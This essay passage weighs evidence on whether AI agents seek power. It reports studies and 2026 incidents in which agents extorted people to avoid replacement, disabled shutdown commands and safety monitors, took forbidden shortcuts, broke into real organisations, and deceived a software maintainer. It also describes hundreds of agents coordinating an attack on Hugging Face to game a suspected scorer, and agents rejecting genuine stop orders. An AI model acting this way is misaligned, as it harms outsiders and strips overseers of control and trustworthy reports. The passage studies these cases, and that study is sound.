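One critic answered in an online discussion that power-seeking is a well-supported pattern in economics, markets, biology and computer security. He argued that current AI systems don't show it only because they aren't yet very powerful, and that a system that never developed it wouldn't be powerful enough for what its makers wanted. Even if someone did build a powerful system that didn't seek power, he thought someone else could easily build a stronger one that did.

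A defender of Amodei replied that an agent can recognize an incentive without acting on it. He cited the many capable people who are not driven mainly by the usefulness of power as a counterexample to the claim that it will strongly shape every sufficiently powerful agent. He then described an AI system asked to write a piece of software. The system might recognize that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing and still just write the code, because its training shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code exists. Its human equivalent is someone who can't find a flaw in the argument for seizing power but isn't moved by it.

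Human restraint is a good counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently powerful agent seeks power, though a defender of the claim can reply that no human is "sufficiently powerful". If this means that people lack the opportunity to take over, it is the reply from prudence, which is reasonable. But if an agent counts as powerful only when it pursues power, then no restrained agent could be a counterexample, and the claim no longer predicts anything.

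His remark about a stronger rival avoids this problem because it concerns competition between developers. It could be true even if most AI systems were as unambitious as most people. The defender accepted that some people have incentives to build reckless systems, but said Amodei was addressing a different argument in that part of his essay.

They also disagreed about which people we should learn from. The defender thought people use both habit and reasoning about consequences, and couldn't have put anyone on the Moon without the latter. But he said research on expertise finds that in most established fields, novices reason everything out from its consequences, while experts have learned to see the right move and make it. Most people also run their lives largely by doing what others do, and often do better that way. Since language models seem to work mainly from habits shaped by training,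 he thought AI systems built on them might too, though he would not want to risk building a very capable one on the strength of this argument.

The critic argued that we can learn little from ordinary people about what powerful agents do, because people fail or settle for mediocrity for many reasons. He would instead study cut-throat competition, where success can be enormous and nothing artificially limits the time or resources competitors can use.

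People who win contests for power, such as presidents, are a biased sample because they are unusually likely to have wanted power all along. But AI systems are also selected, since developers keep the versions that succeed at difficult tasks. If success increasingly depends on outmanoeuvring rivals, the winners of human contests may be a better comparison than the average person. If the tasks mostly involve writing code that someone has asked for, a conscientious employee may be a better comparison.

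Another reader objected that the critic was extrapolating from economics without any measure of how well the theory fits real agents. The programming example at least allows such a measurement, because researchers can give a system a coding task and an unguarded way to exceed its authority, then count how often the system does so.

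## How AI agents have behaved when they could overstep

Researchers have tested AI agents, language models that can use software tools on their own, by giving them ordinary jobs and a way to exceed their authority. In two realistic benchmarks, the agents overstepped in only a few per cent of cases, often after the permitted route had failed. But in the summer of 2026, agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into real organisations' systems. Nobody has reported an agent trying to take lasting control over people, and most known oversteps look like attempts to finish a task.

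An agent that oversteps may be seeking more power than its task requires, taking a forbidden shortcut to finish the task, or role-playing a scenario its testers wrote. A shortcut can also give the agent power, but an agent that takes one password to get past one obstacle is much weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than an agent that collects passwords in case they prove useful.

### Stories that tempt a model

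In the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's researchers placed models in fictional companies. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later study of agents whose employers break the law, says the experiments tested whether an agent would threaten or harm company representatives who were defending the company's legitimate interests. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that models committed extortion and leaked information in scenarios where they faced replacement. The models also behaved differently when the researchers changed how much the situation seemed like a test.

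An agent that resorts to extortion to avoid replacement resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off. But the agent may be continuing a familiar story, because models are trained on human writing that includes many stories about machines fighting their replacement. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that such tests can't easily separate a model's own tendencies from obedience to a fictional role. A model playing a role could still do harm if it mistook a real workplace for a fictional one, but its behaviour would be weak evidence about whether agents in general seek power.

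Experiments on shutdown are similarly hard to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them midway to shut themselves down. The models sometimes disabled the shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. A follow-up analysis found that unclear instructions could explain much of this, since a model may interpret them as putting the problems first. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that it would take substantially more evidence to show that resistance to shutdown threatens catastrophe.

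Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, could make oversteps more common. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built a set of tests called InstrumentalEval to find out whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues regard such tests as more direct than most, but often narrow. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained on four games, each with a loophole, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

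Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, rewarded a model for maximizing its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. The model learned to exploit a cooperative opponent, and it then behaved more selfishly in other tests, including one in which a player decides alone how to divide money with someone else. The result suggests that later training can weaken whatever restraint a model has learned from human writing, although selfishness is not the same as a desire for dominance.

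### When the permitted route is closed

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid fiction by building small workplaces out of files, logs and policy documents. Each of their seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget without approval. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut. They ran ten models on every task under eight conditions, three times each, and the agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The rate depended heavily on the conditions:

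| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but with critical stakes | 4 |
| Policy vague about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The agents almost never took the shortcut when it was useless, even though they had permission, so they weren't gathering access for its own sake. In 74 of the 83 cases supported by a review of the transcripts, they tried the official route first. This looks like Goal Pursuit on a very small scale, with agents using a means because it helps. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed instrumental convergence, because they observed behaviour rather than goals and found no sign of coherent planning against users.

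Even when the official route was blocked, the agents did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. Some may have been unable to use it, so we can't count all of these runs as restraint. In one blocked task, a model called GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. The two models differed much as a campaign manager who forges ballots differs from one who refuses to. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of all the cases in which a model took one.

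Two simple measures also made the Gemini models overstep less often. In a small follow-up with the official route blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck, and a reminder of the policy had the same effect.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) looked for agents that took more power than their task needed, for example by quietly giving themselves unlimited access while creating an account for an auditor. Seven models carried out a total of 2,800 tasks as administrators of a computer system. An automated judge flagged 51 cases, and human reviewers upheld 40 of them, about 1.4 per cent of all tasks. After correction for the judge's errors, the models' estimated rates ranged from 0 to 5.56 per cent. The judge caught every run in which a model had been told to seek power, so it could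 at least detect obvious cases.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate of power-seeking, often started on the next job in the queue before anyone had assigned it. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this to confusion rather than strategy. Threatening to terminate the models for poor results did not make power-seeking more common overall. The judge flagged 1 per cent of tasks with the threat alone and 2 per cent without it, though the samples were too small for the difference to mean much.

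Some models refused orders to stop much more often than they sought extra access. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of genuine security alerts telling it to abandon its work, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. Opus treated the alerts as an impostor's trick, and GPT-5.2 demanded better credentials. Refusing an order because of doubts about who sent it isn't power-seeking, but an operator with a real emergency would still face an agent that kept working.

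Grok 4 Fast behaved best, with no confirmed power-seeking in 400 tasks. It usually gave up on a difficult task after four or five steps, and it completed at most 43 per cent of its work under any condition. Like Ceglowski's idle roommate, it did little harm partly because it was inactive. Such restraint may not last, since customers will generally prefer an agent that keeps trying.

### Oversteps against real organisations

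The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered more serious behaviour during a routine test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs.

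In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but a human refused. AISI says the agent did this to complete its task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The label fits an agent that pursues a request by means its operators never intended. The agent was apparently not trying to rule the maintainer, but it did try to make him act against his own interests.

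The test's design partly explains why the agents overstepped. AISI deliberately gave them internet access and did not tell them to leave real people alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents overstepped even in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models were mistakenly left connected to the internet during tests. The models behaved quite differently, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. One got into a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted records there. This may have been more a mistake about the scenario than a decision to go beyond it. Another read a stranger's personal information after its attempts to abort failed, and an internal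 research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off. Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software that real systems then installed.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Anthropic found three of these incidents by scanning 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth later because the scan had missed some transcripts. The low rate may be weak evidence of restraint, because most of those agents presumably had no internet connection and so had little opportunity to break into a real business, just as most people have little opportunity to stage a coup.

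### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The largest incident began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

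*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's designers that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the permitted way. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing what the tasks asked. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked. In fact, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

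Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. The model labeled 97 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

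None of these motives is a desire to control anyone. If the labels are roughly right, hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems to pass an exam. This supports Russell's point about the coffee robot, that an agent can have a reason to do harm without wanting to dominate anyone, and it weakens Zador and LeCun's argument. The agents' interest in credentials and infrastructure also went beyond finding a shortcut for one task. One agent reasoned that acquiring general capabilities could be useful to its peers, which is close to Bostrom's reason for expecting agents to gather resources.

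Other behaviour fits the usual picture of instrumental convergence less well. Several agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin or end their own runs but might give the others useful information. One had a large budget left and hesitated, then decided that it had almost no chance of succeeding anyway. Instrumental reasoning can explain why it stopped protecting itself, since survival doesn't help an agent that can't reach its goal, but not why an agent that cared only about its own score would help the others. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and one researcher suggested this as an explanation, but the investigators did not pursue it.

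The agents often recognized that they were exceeding their task. One refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

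More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part in it. But about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, so they count as little more than one case.

Wijk and colleagues warn that their understanding depends heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the material for them and was one of the models involved in the attack. They suspect it was too charitable to the agents. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

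### Few oversteps and few opportunities

These cases give critics of the thesis a good deal of support. The agents stayed within bounds in 112 of AISI's 122 runs and in about 95 per cent of the runs by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues. None of them attempted a takeover. Even the agents inside Hugging Face's systems seem to have sought little there beyond help with the test. When the search found no connection to the test's own infrastructure, one of the main coordinators apparently lost interest. We would expect this behaviour from an agent with a bounded goal, and it is some evidence against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

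Defenders of instrumental convergence can answer that nobody gave these agents grand ambitions, and that an exam was enough to produce break-ins, deception and cooperation among hundreds of agents against their operators' wishes. They can also say that the agents could not have held much power for long. Hugging Face locked them out within days, and something, probably an outside process, had already ended many of their runs. Given that, Tarsney's result implies that the absence of any serious takeover attempt is weak evidence about agents with a realistic chance of near-absolute power.

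I find the defenders more persuasive about takeover, but their argument also limits what they can claim. A break-in to pass a test shows that an agent will overstep for a modest goal, but not that it would take much greater power if it could, particularly if the extra power would not improve its score.

The tests were also unusual. Impossible or very difficult tasks give an agent more reason to cheat than most office work does. AISI and OpenAI had switched off filters that normally block dangerous hacking, so their results do not show how often the public versions of these models would overstep. But because such filters restrain a model from outside, turning them off may better show what the model would do by itself.

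Models may also recognize they are in a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model could suspect a test without writing it down. It might behave better than usual to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody real will get hurt. AISI could not determine to what extent its agents believed the people they deceived were fictional.

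Counts of real incidents vary too much to give a reliable rate. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold listed 59 public cases between July 2025 and September 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 a day in the month before 7 August 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The two organisations must be counting very different things. The disclosure fully explained the cause in fewer than a quarter of Manifold's cases, so outsiders often can't tell whether an agent was seeking extra power or just trying to finish a job.

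The cause of the behaviour is also unclear in more recent disclosures. Two OpenAI agents weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs in early October 2026, but OpenAI could not tell whether they had followed instructions too zealously or tended to avoid oversight, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspects that this behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.
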